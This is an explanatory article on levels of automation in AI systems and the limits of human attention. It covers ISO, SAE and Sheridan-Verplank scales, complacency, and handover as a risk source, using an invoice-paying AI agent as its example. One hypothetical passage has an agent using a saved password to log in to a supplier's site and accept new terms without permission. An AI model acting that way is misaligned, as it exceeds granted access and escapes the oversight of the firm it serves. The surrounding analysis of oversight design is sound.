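# Levels of automation in AI systems and the limits of human attention

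## Who does what when a task is automated, and what attention is

A level of automation describes how much of a task a technical system does without human intervention. At the lowest level a person does the whole task, and at the highest the system does. At the levels in between, the person who used to do the task becomes the system's overseer, who watches it, approves what it prepares, or waits until she is needed. Most of what researchers know about overseers comes from cockpits, control rooms and cars, but people now oversee automated systems in office work too.

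Suppose a clerk in a manufacturing firm's accounts department used to pay suppliers' invoices herself. She opened each one, compared it with the purchase order and delivery note, keyed in the amount and grouped the payments for the bank. Now an AI agent does all of that, and the clerk watches it and has to step in when it makes a mistake. Companies already sell such software. According to PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say*, an agent from the software company Coupa ran 14 batches with 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million in its first five weeks in production. The figures, from August 2026, are Coupa's own.

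### The clerk's four roles

While the clerk does the work herself, she is its operator. The work takes skill and time, but it also keeps her informed. Because she has typed in the invoice figures, she knows that the packaging supplier bills about $4,800 a month and that one haulier tends to send the same invoice twice.

An approver leaves the preparation to the system and decides whether the result goes ahead. Coupa's agent stops at this point, and a person or a separate system has to approve the release before the money moves. If a person releases each batch as a whole, one decision covers on average 171 payments and about $1.4 million. An approver needs time for each decision, the information to make it and the authority to refuse. In The Paypers' *ApprovalMax launches AI layer for bill approvals*, Dan Schonfeld, finance chief of the approval-software company ApprovalMax, says that approvers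 rarely lack authority. He says they lack information, which often sits in another system, and that people check thoroughly when they have time and rely on memory when they do not. Schonfeld's company sells a remedy for this, and his remark is an industry opinion, not a measurement. He also points out that whoever approved a wrong payment remains accountable for it.

If the agent pays without asking and the clerk can only stop a payment that looks wrong, she is a monitor. Payments go through unless she stops them, whereas an approver has to agree before any money leaves the account. Nothing prompts her, so she has to notice the wrong payment among hundreds of right ones.

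A stand-in does other work, such as closing the month's books, until the agent passes her a case it cannot settle. Passing on the case is called escalation, and the transfer of control that may follow is called the handover. Tipalti, another vendor, says that customers widen the range of things its new payments agent does alone, and that the agent escalates exceptions when they need human judgment. PYMNTS's *Tungsten Automation Says Scale Will Keep Humans in the Payment Loop* gives large amounts and unusual locations as typical exceptions. A stand-in must be reachable, drop what she is doing, work out what has happened and still know how to do the job. The University of York's guidance on robotic and autonomous systems, *Considering human/machine interactions*, lists the handover, and the situational awareness it may require, as a particular concern. Because the agent escalates only the cases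 that its own tests mark as doubtful, an error that passes those tests never reaches the stand-in.

Monitoring and standing by to take over are easy to confuse because the person mostly does nothing in both. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, distinguishes them for drivers. Up to level 2 of its scale, where the car assists with steering, acceleration and braking, NHTSA tells drivers, "You drive, you monitor." At level 3, the car handles all aspects of driving, and the driver only has to remain available to take over.

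At work, one person can have more than one role. The clerk in the example is a monitor until she sees something wrong and a stand-in from then on. Air traffic controllers also combine these roles. According to *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers*, they watch for deviations and failures and take over when necessary. Human-factors specialists call this supervisory control. In *Sources of Risk of AI Systems*, Steimers and Schneider (2022) call anything that validates or approves a system's decisions a "critic". One kind of critic is a human who intervenes in critical situations or acknowledges the system's decisions. They warn that adding this human does not automatically reduce the risk and may add new risks, because people differ in how fast they react and how well they understand the situation.

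The word "agent" can refer to either side of the arrangement. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal, such as running commands or making payments. Such software is older than the current products, and ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2020), a technical report from the international standards body, already covers intelligent software agents that act without active user input. In the ISO standards on AI, an external agent is the human or other system outside the AI system that controls it or takes over from it. Steimers and Schneider use the term in this sense when they describe today's AI systems as open to control by an external agent. So the payment software is the AI agent and the clerk is the external agent. The external agent need not be a person. Coupa's "separate system" would qualify, and if a firm let a second AI agent check the first, the second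 would be an agent in both senses.

### Attention and workload

Attention is the capacity to process some of the available information at the expense of the rest. Psychologists commonly distinguish three forms, and the clerk needs all three, in proportions that vary by role.

Selective attention picks the relevant signal out of many. When the clerk approves a batch of 171 payments, the screen may show her a supplier, an amount, an account number, a due date and a cost code for each. That makes 855 entries, one of which may be wrong. If she looks at the amounts, she can miss a changed account number even though it is on the screen.

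Someone monitoring an automated system depends most on sustained attention, the ability to keep watching over time. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* describes a progressive vigilance decrement in operators who must focus for long periods on a system that very rarely fails, meaning that they detect fewer of the rare signals as the watch goes on. The alerts that matter are few and hard to pick out from the noise. Attention can also move from the task to unrelated concerns, which is called mind wandering. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* likens this to the distance that automation puts between operators and their work. A clerk can therefore look at the payment screen all afternoon without taking in what it shows.

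Divided attention is attention spread over several tasks at once. Few firms will pay someone only to watch an agent that seldom errs, so the clerk gets other duties, which take attention away from the agent. A stand-in's attention is normally divided in this way, so she starts every takeover in the middle of another task.

How much attention remains depends on workload, the share of a person's limited mental capacity that her tasks take up at a given moment. High workload leaves no room for careful checks, and very low workload lets attention wander. Average workload is a poor measure of either problem. An agent that removes nine-tenths of the clerk's keying lowers her workload for the month, but if it escalates thirty unusual invoices on the afternoon before the books close, her workload that afternoon may be higher than it ever was when she paid everything by hand. Designers tend to overlook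 such effects when they assume that automation simply replaces human work with machine work. Researchers call this assumption the substitution myth, but according to the study of air traffic controllers, automation also creates new loads for the people who operate and troubleshoot the system.

### Situation awareness and how overseers lose it

An overseer needs an up-to-date understanding of the situation, and uses attention to build it. The standard account of this understanding is Mica Endsley's model of situation awareness. *Physiological sensing for situational awareness* describes the model's three levels: perceiving the relevant elements, comprehending what they mean together, and projecting how they will develop in the near future.

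Suppose an invoice from the packaging supplier arrives for $48,000 where the usual figure is $4,800. At level 1 the clerk sees the amount. At level 2 she understands it, which requires knowing things the screen doesn't show, such as what the supplier normally charges and whether the firm has ordered a year's stock at once. At level 3 she foresees that the payment will leave the account short on Friday, when the wages go out. Each level depends on the one below, but a clerk who sees the figure may still not understand what it means.

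Three terms describe how overseers of automated systems fall short of this, and writers on the subject often run them together.

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants, so someone who rarely checks a reliable system may not be complacent. Assume that one check takes the clerk three minutes, or $2 of her time, and catches nine wrong payments in ten. Assume also that a wrong payment costs the firm the full amount, which averages about $8,400 in Coupa's figures. If the agent errs once in 1,000 payments, a check saves $7.56 on average and is worth making. If it errs once in 10,000, a check saves only 76 cents, less than the $2 it costs. The break-even point is near one error in 3,800. However, the clerk learns the error rate mainly by checking, and a complacent clerk has stopped. She may also be complacent for months without causing a loss,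 because complacency describes her habit, not the outcome. According to Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), complacency tends to appear when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention.

Automation bias means following a system's advice, or its silence, instead of checking for oneself. Suppose the agent labels the $48,000 invoice "matches purchase order" and the clerk releases it because of the label, although the order for $4,800 is one click away. She has paid attention to the invoice, but she has relied on the label instead of checking the order. The absence of a warning can have the same effect. The Paypers' *BILL launches agentic AI tools for SMB finance teams* reports that the finance platform BILL flags invoices awaiting approval when they deviate from a vendor's billing history. An approver who grows used to these flags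 may assume that an unflagged invoice is correct.

Complacency and automation bias overlap here, and researchers do not all distinguish them in the same way. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues link automation bias to wrong advice from the system and complacency to missing advice. Under the definitions given here, a system's failure to flag a problem can involve both. Complacency is then the clerk's habit, built up over weeks, of checking too seldom, and automation bias is her taking the absence of a flag to mean that a particular invoice is fine.

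An overseer is out of the loop when she has lost situation awareness or skill because the system does the work. Suppose the agent stops at the $48,000 invoice and hands it to the clerk. She gives it her full attention and has not trusted bad advice or skipped a check, but she still cannot decide what to do. She has not dealt with this supplier for eight months and does not know that the firm changed its ordering schedule in spring. She also cannot tell which of the agent's earlier steps went through, and she only partly remembers how to recall a payment from the bank.

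Slides from the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, sort these problems by Endsley's levels. Complacency and automation bias are losses at level 1, because people stop looking at the process or at the data behind the system's decision. At level 2, people look but don't understand what the automation is doing when it fails, so they intervene wrongly, too late or not at all. Together, the two losses make up the out-of-the-loop syndrome. The scheme leaves out lost skill, which concerns what the clerk can do rather than what she knows at the moment.

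### The problem, and four views of it

Automation removes the activity that kept a person informed, but she must still handle the hardest cases. Direct control involves planning, deciding and carrying out a strategy, whereas passive monitoring only requires her to scan information and compare it with what she learned before. The review of autopilots and mind wandering links this change to lost manual skill and a weaker sense of control. The remaining cases also get harder, since the agent settles the ordinary invoices and leaves her the ones that fit no pattern. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* describes these interventions as very few but critically important, and an unprepared operator may struggle to find the source of the failure or the right response. *Human control of AI systems* cites the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant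 and the loss of Air France flight 447 between Rio de Janeiro and Paris, where the operators could neither assess the cause of the failure nor work out how to resolve it. The NRC's *AI Guardrails for Human Use*, a set of slides on the US nuclear regulator's website, says that people who are out of the loop cannot effectively make up for an AI system's limits. An invoice clerk has more time than a pilot, and her mistakes cost money rather than lives, but she also depends on knowledge she gained by doing the work herself.

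People who accept this description still disagree about what to do. The international standards ISO/IEC 22989 and ISO/IEC 23894 represent the view that an organisation should classify the level of automation and manage the handover as a source of risk. Designers want to choose the level so that the person stays involved. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored this idea with intermediate levels between fully manual and fully automatic control. Sceptics doubt that people make dependable monitors at all. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, whose warnings Endsley, in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), considers still pertinent for AI. The legal view makes oversight a duty, so a person must be able to oversee the system and stop it.

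## The standards' view: classify the level and treat handover as a risk source

ISO and the IEC, its partner for electrical and electronic standards, publish their AI standards jointly. An organisation that follows them first works out how much of a task its system does unaided, then examines what could go wrong when a person has to take over. Both steps depend on a vocabulary that differs from everyday speech.

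### Automation, autonomy and heteronomy

The vocabulary comes from *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC 22989:2022), which defines a system as automated if it functions without human intervention under specified conditions. An agent that pays invoices below $5,000 from known suppliers is therefore automated under those conditions, even though a clerk still pays the rest.

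A system is autonomous only if it can modify its intended domain of use or its goal without external intervention, control or oversight. A heteronomous system is constrained by such intervention, control or oversight.

Under these definitions, a process is automated if it runs without human intervention. Whether a system is autonomous or heteronomous depends on whether anything outside it, including other software, controls it. If an accounts department lets a second AI agent release the payments that the first one prepares, the process is automated because no human intervenes, but the first agent is still heteronomous because the second controls it. A firm can therefore remove every person from a process without making any system in it autonomous.

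### The seven levels

Clause 5.13 of the standard puts these terms into a table with seven levels. The highest is autonomy, and the other six are for heteronomous systems. The invoice agent could be at any of the seven, depending on how the firm sets it up.

| Level | What it means | The invoice agent at this level | What the clerk does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | The operator fully controls the system | The accounting software only stores what the clerk types | Pays every invoice herself |
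| Assistance | The system helps an operator who does the task | The software reads the invoice and suggests an amount and a cost code | Corrects the suggestions and makes the payment |
| Partial automation | Some functions run by themselves, and an external agent stays in control | The agent matches invoices with orders and groups the payments | Releases each batch |
| Conditional automation | The system does a specific job continuously, and an external agent is ready to take over | The agent pays the invoices that match and escalates the others | Does other work until a case arrives |
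| High automation | The system does parts of its mission without outside intervention | The agent handles all domestic invoices, including the disputed ones | Pays the foreign invoices |
| Full automation | The system does its whole mission without outside intervention | The agent handles every invoice under rules the firm has set | Has no part in the payments |
| Autonomy | The system can change its own domain of use or goal | The agent stops paying suppliers and invests the firm's cash, and this is within its powers | Has no part in the payments and no say in the goal |

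Coupa's agent fits partial automation, because someone or something else has to release the payments. Tipalti's fits conditional automation when it escalates exceptions, but its customers decide how much it does alone. A customer who lets the agent do more alone can move it to a higher level without installing new software. A firm therefore has to classify its own set-up, whatever the vendor calls the product, and reclassify it when it changes the settings.

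High automation differs from conditional automation in that nobody has to stand by for the part of the work the system handles, though that part may be smaller.

When the clerk acts as a monitor, payments go out unless she stops them. This arrangement has no obvious place in the table. It could be called partial automation, because she remains in control, or conditional automation, because she is ready to take over. But partial automation would require her to watch the payments, while conditional automation would let her do other work until the agent calls her.

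### Are the AI agents of 2026 autonomous?

Most people use "autonomous" more loosely than ISO/IEC 22989 does. bidt's *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from a Bavarian institute for research on digital transformation, points out that the ISO definition contradicts several others. The German engineering academy acatech calls a system autonomous if it can reach a predetermined goal without human control or detailed programming, adapting to the situation. The US standards institute NIST likewise assumes that human operators or another system assign the goals. An agent that pays every invoice unaided is autonomous by acatech's definition but only fully automated by ISO's, because the firm gave it the goal of paying invoices.

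Steimers and Schneider concluded in 2022 that every existing AI system was heteronomous. They argued that people keep complete supervision and far-reaching control because they specify the learning algorithm, the training data and the task. They were responding to the common belief that a machine-learning system writes its own rules and therefore governs itself.

This argument is harder to apply to AI agents because they can choose their own steps. An agent told to pay invoices might search the firm's email for a missing order or write a short program to compare two lists. But the firm still sets the goal and the domain and can change both, so the agent remains heteronomous even though it chooses the means. The claim about supervision is now less convincing, because choosing an agent's training data does not amount to supervising the payments it makes months later.

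An agent that leaves its domain is harder to classify. Suppose it cannot match an invoice, so it finds a saved password, logs in to the supplier's website and accepts new payment terms without anyone's permission or knowledge. It seems more accurate to say that the agent has broken out of its intended domain than to say that it has modified its domain of use without oversight and is therefore autonomous. The firm's intention has not changed, and the firm can still withdraw the password.

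If the firm could no longer stop the agent at all, the agent would be in an "out of control state". ISO/IEC's technical specification TS 8200, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), defines this as a state in which a system cannot receive or carry out feasible control instructions, for instance because of a broken connection or a security problem.

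By the standard's definition, an ordinary payments agent in 2026 is still heteronomous, but that doesn't mean anyone is watching it. According to TS 8200, heteronomous systems range from those under direct external control to those under none.

The vocabulary in ISO/IEC 22989 is also being revised, and the British standards body BSI lists the standard as current but under review. DIN's *Information technology* (2025), a notice from the German standards body, describes a first amendment that adds terms for generative AI. Consultation on the European version of that amendment, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), closed in November 2025, and publication is listed for March 2027. ISO/IEC registered a second amendment as a new project in October 2025. Since the first amendment only adds terms, it will probably leave the seven levels in place.

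### Handover as a risk source

The companion standard on risk, ISO/IEC 23894, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), extends ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, which defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. A risk source is an element that can give rise to risk, alone or together with others, and it need not be a fault. A handover is a risk source even when it goes well, because its outcome depends on whether a particular person has time and is paying attention.

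According to *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*, an overview from the American standards institute ANSI, Annex B of the standard lists seven common risk sources, including the complexity of the environment, hardware issues and the level of automation. Clause B.4 covers the level of automation. The quotation below comes from an unofficial copy of ISO/IEC (2023) on Scribd, so the exact wording is uncertain. At any level that keeps someone or something outside the system on standby, "the handover from the system to the agent can be a risk source". The clause gives time constraints and the agent's attention as examples. In the invoice case, the agent is the clerk.

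The copy refers readers to clause 5.2 of ISO/IEC 22989 for more about the levels, but they are in clause 5.13. Clause 5.2 is about strong, weak, general and narrow AI. The wrong number may be left over from a draft, or whoever made the copy may have introduced it by mistake.

*Risk Management and ISO/IEC 23894* (Deussen, 2022) describes how risk sources fit into the risk management process. Deussen edited the standard and works for Microsoft. An organisation first defines the scope and its risk criteria, including how it will measure consequences and likelihood. It then identifies what is at stake, the risk sources, the possible outcomes and its existing controls. Next it analyses how severe and likely the consequences are, and compares the result with its criteria. If the comparison shows that it needs to act, it treats the risk.

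Suppose the firm using the invoice agent will tolerate an expected loss of $2,000 a month from missed handovers. At noon on the last working day of the month, the agent escalates 30 invoices, and the bank stops taking payments at 4 p.m. The clerk needs 12 minutes for each invoice, so she settles 20 in time, and the agent pays the other ten at the deadline. If one escalated invoice in ten is wrong, the firm can expect one wrong payment, which would cost it about $8,400 at the average amount in Coupa's figures.

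The calculation so far includes only the time constraint. If the clerk is absorbed in the monthly accounts and doesn't see the messages until 1 p.m., 15 invoices remain at the deadline and the expected loss rises to $12,600. Apart from the average payment, these numbers are invented. A real assessor would have to get them from her own firm, because clause B.4 contains no figures for how much time or attention is enough.

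Deussen lists seven ways to treat a risk, and the firm could use any of them here:

- avoid the risk by keeping month-end invoices out of the agent's hands
- take more risk on purpose, because a wider role for the agent saves more than it loses
- remove the risk source by having the agent return doubtful invoices to the supplier, so that no handover takes place
- change the likelihood by spreading the escalations over the month or training a second clerk
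- change the consequences by holding undecided invoices until the next day
- share the risk with an insurer or, by contract, with the vendor
- retain the risk by an informed decision

Holding the invoices looks best in this example. Ten payments go out late instead of unchecked, which costs $500 at a late fee of $50 each. If the clerk starts an hour late, the cost rises to $750, which the firm still tolerates. Steimers and Schneider describe the same idea for factory robots. A system that is very uncertain about a prediction could request a human check, but a robot arm working next to people would first have to move into a safe state. This makes the handover less urgent, because nothing irreversible happens while the person is thinking.

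Their warning about slow human reactions also affects how risk is assessed. One of the three factors they give for workplace risk is the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. If an assessor treats the clerk as a safeguard that always works, the assessment understates the risk. The assessor can avoid this by asking the clerk, who knows best what the last afternoon of the month is like. ISO/IEC 23894 notes that people affected by automated decisions can say where human oversight may be necessary.

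However, no firm has to do any of this. Deussen stresses that ISO/IEC 23894 only gives guidance, sets no requirements and can't be used for certification. Firms that want a certificate use ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. ANSI sells it in a package with the other two standards.

### Monitoring and approval also use attention

Clause B.4 mentions attention only in connection with the handover. Car engineers use a scale, SAE International's J3016 (2021), that shows what the clause leaves out. ISO publishes a technically equivalent text as PAS 22736 (ISO/SAE, 2021). The scale runs from Level 0, no driving automation, through driver assistance, partial, conditional and high automation to Level 5, full driving automation. The names nearly match those of the six heteronomous levels in ISO/IEC 22989. J3016 has no counterpart to autonomy, and even a Level 5 car goes where its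 passengers want.

The two scales differ most clearly in how they treat the person. J3016 assigns a role to the driver as well as to the car, and in NHTSA's description that role changes from monitoring to standing by between Levels 2 and 3. According to Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, a law firm's summary, a Level 2 driver also decides when to switch the system on and off, and must immediately take over the whole driving task whenever required. At Level 3 she becomes a "fallback-ready user" while the system is on. From Level 4 upwards, the car does not depend on her as a fallback.

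ISO's conditional automation corresponds closely to Level 3, since both require someone who is ready to take over. Partial automation matches Level 2 less closely, because ISO/IEC 22989 keeps the external agent in control but doesn't specify how closely she has to watch, while J3016 requires her to watch all the time. Under J3016, the clerk who can stop any payment but receives no alerts has a Level 2 job, even if her firm describes her as a back-up.

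Clause B.4 deals with handover at Level 3. At Level 2, the driver has to stay attentive for the whole journey, and a lapse can cause an accident without any request to take over. People who check invoice payments can also make mistakes without a handover. Coupa's agent made about 479 payments a week. A monitor who looks at each one for 30 seconds spends four hours a week on them, and an approver who checks each for three minutes spends 24 hours. Neither is waiting for a handover, so an assessor who looks only for handovers would find no risk source in either job, although both can go wrong when someone is tired or has too many payments to check.

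B.4 of the standard gives time and attention as examples, and an assessor may add others under the same heading. ISO's committees for road vehicles have gone further. *Road vehicles — Human performance and state in the context of automated driving* (2020) covers both drivers who must stay engaged and those who must be ready as a fallback. *Road vehicles — Driver readiness and intervention management* (2025) is specifically about Level 2. A firm assessing a person who monitors a system from an office could borrow from these documents, but it would have to work out what readiness means for someone at a desk.

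### The parts of a handover

TS 8200 describes the handover in more detail. Its main term is the controller, an authorised human or other external agent that performs a control. The controller works through control points, the parts of a system's interface where control is possible, such as a switch or a software function. For the invoice agent, these might be a pause button, a payment limit, a list of blocked suppliers and the release of each batch. The control points that serve a particular purpose form a span of control. To stop a duplicate payment, the clerk needs the pause button and the batch release but not the payment limit.

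A transfer of control is a change of controller. It consists of disengagement, in which one controller releases a set of control points, and engagement, in which another takes them over, possibly with a confirmation. Suppose scheduling software normally releases the batches. When the $48,000 invoice turns up, the software gives up the release function for that batch, the clerk takes it over, and a prompt to confirm appears on her screen.

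According to the specification, a transfer does not include any use of the controls, so the handover can be complete before the clerk has opened the invoice. This is useful for engineers, who can test whether the release function passed to her and whether the software still had access to it, but it leaves out whether she understood the case. A log entry showing engagement at 2.03 p.m. proves that she had the power to stop the payment then, but she may not have known until 2.20 that she should.

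Control also requires that the system can show its state to the controller and can accept and execute her instructions. TS 8200 recommends that each state last long enough for people to test it and perform operations on it. If a batch stays in the state "ready to send" for only two seconds, the clerk can't press the pause button in time, whereas half an hour in that state gives her a time budget of half an hour. The specification also warns that some side effects are irreversible. A firm may never recover a payment to a fraudster, so a control point after the transfer to the bank is far less useful than one before it.

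The cost of control consists of the resources a control uses up and its effects on the surroundings. The resources are time, space, energy, material and any other consumable items, and the specification treats the cost of transferring control separately. Attention is not listed, though it could count as a consumable item, since the attention the clerk gives to one invoice is not available for another. An engineer who goes through the named resources will probably count the 12 minutes the clerk spends on an invoice but forget the accounts she was working on, where she may need several more minutes to find her place after each interruption. The introduction to TS 8200 comes closer to addressing this, as it calls for minimal interruption to the external agent and notes that uncertainty during a transfer can arise on the agent's side as well as the system's.

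ISO's catalogue shows ISO/IEC TS 8200 in its first edition, from April 2024.

### The case for classification

Classification makes it harder for a firm to be vague about what its employees have to do. A vendor that advertises "autonomous payments" may mean anything from a tool that prepares batches to one that nobody checks. If the contract specifies conditional automation, the buyer learns that someone must be ready to take over. She can ask who that is, during which hours, and how quickly they must respond. If nobody at the firm can do it, she knows before the purchase that the product is unsuitable at that level.

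A common vocabulary also lets people in different trades compare systems, as long as they use the names of the levels and not the numbers, which are easy to get wrong. For example, Steimers and Schneider write that ISO/IEC 22989 has seven levels, but they number them from 0 (no automation) to 7 (an autonomous system), which would make eight. They also put full automation at level 6. Their upper numbers fit a count that starts at one, but their lowest fits one that starts at zero.

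The same level number can also mean different things on different scales. *Autonomy*, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, draws on the SAE levels and ISO definitions to define six levels of human-machine teamwork. Its level 4 has a human supervisor, whereas an SAE Level 4 car needs nobody to stand by. A manager who knows only the car scale could read "level 4" in a software description and remove the supervisor.

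Some designers object to giving a whole system a single label and prefer to set the level separately for each stage of a task. The invoice agent, for example, may read invoices unaided but need approval to pay them. A firm can partly meet this objection by classifying each function separately, but this takes more work and loses some of the simplicity that makes the levels attractive.

The label's most practical benefit is that it can trigger a risk assessment. Once a firm labels its agent "conditional automation", clause B.4 puts the handover on the list of things to examine, and any change of level is a reason to examine it again. Without the label, the firm might not consider the handover until the first time a month-end goes wrong.

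There is some evidence that such lists are useful. Steimers and Schneider tested their own list of risk sources, which includes the degree of automation and control, against fatal accidents of recent years. They checked whether an assessment based on the list would have had to address the technical deficiencies that investigators later found. They found only one gap, hardware weaknesses, and added it to the list. But the test was done in hindsight and concerned technical deficiencies. Matching a known accident to a listed risk source is easier than foreseeing that the clerk will be in a meeting when the agent needs her.

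## The designers' view: choose the level for each stage of the task

Human-factors engineers, who fit machines to the people working with them, want to influence how a system is designed, whereas an organisation that follows the ISO standards classifies a system after it has been designed. These engineers think designers should choose the level of automation by considering how each option would affect the person's workload, awareness and skill. The same payment software could refer every invoice to the clerk or none of them, and the technology doesn't determine which is better.

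### Ten levels, from an undersea arm to an invoice

The best-known scale began with underwater robots. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people remotely control undersea vehicles, especially the vehicles' mechanical arms and sensors. Divers were reaching the limits of depth, and nobody yet knew how to build a robot that could do the varied jobs on the seabed alone. A practical answer was to add a modest computer to a remote-controlled arm. An operator could then teach the arm a routine, such as taking a nut off a bolt, and run it by pressing a button. She could take back control at any time by pulling the control stick. But the stick didn't move while the computer moved the arm, so their positions no longer matched when she took over.

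Sheridan and Verplank listed ten ways to divide work between a person and a computer. The table applies their list to the invoice agent, using the later version in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000).

| Level | What the computer does | The invoice agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The clerk decides and pays |
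| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | The screen lists "pay", "hold", "query" and "reject" |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shows only "pay" and "query" |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen recommends "pay", and the clerk makes the payment |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The agent pays once the clerk has clicked |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | The agent pays at 3 p.m. unless the clerk stops it |
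| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The agent pays and sends the clerk a notice |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The agent pays and keeps a log |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The agent pays and reports what it rates as unusual |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The agent pays and accepts no instructions from the clerk |

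Levels 5, 6 and 7 differ in what happens when the clerk does nothing. Suppose a batch is ready at 2 p.m. and she is in a meeting until four. If the agent needs her approval, the batch is still waiting when she comes back. If it gives her an hour to veto, the money goes out at three. If it acts and then informs her, the money goes out at two and she finds a notice when she returns. A clerk who sits at her desk and reads every message gets nearly the same result from approval and veto, so a firm will not learn which is safer from a trial with attentive clerks.

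The better choice depends on whether a late payment or an unchecked one does more harm. Assume, as before, that a late payment costs $50 and a wrong one $8,400. If the agent errs once in 1,000 payments, an unchecked payment loses $8.40 on average, so it makes sense to let routine invoices go out unless the clerk objects. If one in ten of the invoices that the agent's own tests mark as doubtful is wrong, leaving one unchecked loses $840 on average, so those should wait for her approval. The break-even error rate is one in 168, but for a $500,000 invoice it is one in 10,000, so a firm may want to require approval for large payments even when the agent is reliable.

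The veto level is also the closest match for the clerk who monitors payments and can stop them, a role with no obvious place among ISO's levels. Much still depends on details the scale doesn't specify, such as how long she has to stop a payment and whether she is alerted when that time starts. Informing her afterwards helps if she can still recall the payment from the bank or correct the agent before it repeats the mistake.

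The ten steps measure different things. From 2 to 4, the computer offers the person fewer and fewer options. From 5 to 7, she has less and less power to stop it from acting, and from 7 to 10 she learns less about what it has done. A designer might want to combine these differently, for example with an agent that needs approval for each payment but does not report the alternatives it rejected. The list also covers only deciding and acting. An agent that reads 500 invoices, matches them with orders and leaves every decision to the clerk would be at level 1 or 2, although it has done most of the work.

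### Four stages, each with its own level

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens dealt with this by splitting the task. Their model has four stages, which roughly follow the way a person processes information:

- acquiring information, as when the agent collects invoices from the firm's email
- analysing it, as when the agent matches an invoice with an order or predicts Friday's bank balance
- selecting a decision, such as paying the invoice or querying it
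- carrying the decision out, by sending the payment to the bank

Each stage has its own level of automation. The clerk's firm could automate the first two stages almost completely, have the agent suggest a decision, and keep the payment manual. Another firm could leave the decision to the clerk and automate the other stages.

Air traffic control shaped much of this work. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) traces the pressure to automate it to the need for safety and efficiency, the availability of the technology, and the desire to support the controller. Availability is a poor guide for a designer, because a computer may be able to take over a stage without leaving the controller better off.

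Slides hosted by NASA illustrate the choice with a display that warns of nearby aircraft. The slides reduce the four stages to two, assessing the situation and deciding what to do. For assessment, a low level of automation shows all nearby traffic, while a high level shows only the aircraft likely to be the greatest threat. For the decision, a low level offers possible manoeuvres and a high level gives a command to climb. A pilot who sees all the traffic has a chance of noticing a wrong command, but if the display has left out a dangerous aircraft, she has nothing to check it against, even if she makes the decision entirely herself.

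The designer proposes a level of automation for a stage and asks how it would affect the person. Parasuraman and colleagues give four primary criteria for this, which are mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill. If the proposed level does badly on these, the designer changes it and evaluates it again. The designer then considers secondary criteria, chiefly how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision or action would be. For air traffic control, Parasuraman and colleagues recommended high automation for gathering and analysing information, but only low automation for high-risk decisions.

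For example, suppose a radiologist uses a diagnostic aid to read 1,000 chest scans, ten of which show a tumour. The aid fetches each scan and the patient's earlier ones, compares them, marks suspicious spots and estimates how likely each is to be a tumour, so acquisition and analysis are highly automated. Decision automation is low because the aid lists the usual options, such as a biopsy, another scan in three months or no action, without recommending one. The radiologist chooses an option and orders any biopsy or scan herself.

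If the aid marks 59 of the 1,000 scans, including nine of the ten with tumours, the radiologist can read those 59 in full and give each of the others one minute. This reduces her workload from about 67 hours, at four minutes for every scan, to about 20. Her situation awareness stays reasonably good because she still looks at every scan. She also keeps her skill in choosing a treatment, though she gets less practice in finding faint spots without help. The main weakness is complacency, because one tumour is among the 941 unmarked scans and she will find it only if she keeps looking properly during that one minute.

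The secondary criteria explain why the designers should not automate the decision as well. Of the 59 marked scans, nine show tumours and 50 are from healthy people. If the aid ordered a biopsy for every marked scan, those 50 people would undergo a needle procedure they didn't need. The radiologist can rule out many of these false alarms because she knows, for instance, that a patient had pneumonia last winter.

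Still, the stages are less separate in practice than in the model. When the aid puts the chance of a tumour at 2 per cent, it has partly made the decision to do nothing, even though it makes no recommendation. So even if a designer sets decision automation low to protect the radiologist's judgement, the automated analysis may still influence it. One remedy is to have her record her first impression before she sees the aid's marks, but this takes up some of the time the aid saves.

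### Adaptive automation: changing the level during the work

In the approach described so far, the designer chooses the levels once. *What to Automate* (2013) attributes much of the loss in efficiency, performance and safety that can come with automation to fixing its type and level in advance. The clerk's work varies too much for one setting. On a quiet day she could approve every invoice and stay familiar with the suppliers, but approving every invoice on the last afternoon of the month would overwhelm her.

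Adaptive automation changes the level as conditions change. The system takes on more work when the person's workload is high and hands some back when it is low. Handing work back is easy to overlook because it makes the system less efficient in the short term, but it is meant to keep the person informed and in practice.

Such a system needs a trigger for the change. It can respond to events, such as the last day of the month or a queue of more than 20 invoices. It can measure performance, such as how long the clerk takes over each approval. Or it can use signals from the body, such as heart rate or brain activity. Researchers call the attempt to infer a person's condition from measurements "operator functional state classification". *Human automation interaction research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013) covers its methods and problems, along with the origins of adaptive automation.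 Events are the easiest trigger to build, but they reveal little about the particular person. A queue of 20 invoices may be no trouble for an experienced clerk and too much for her replacement. Performance measures reveal more, but by the time the replacement's approvals slow down, she is already overloaded. If they speed up, the cause may be skill or carelessness.

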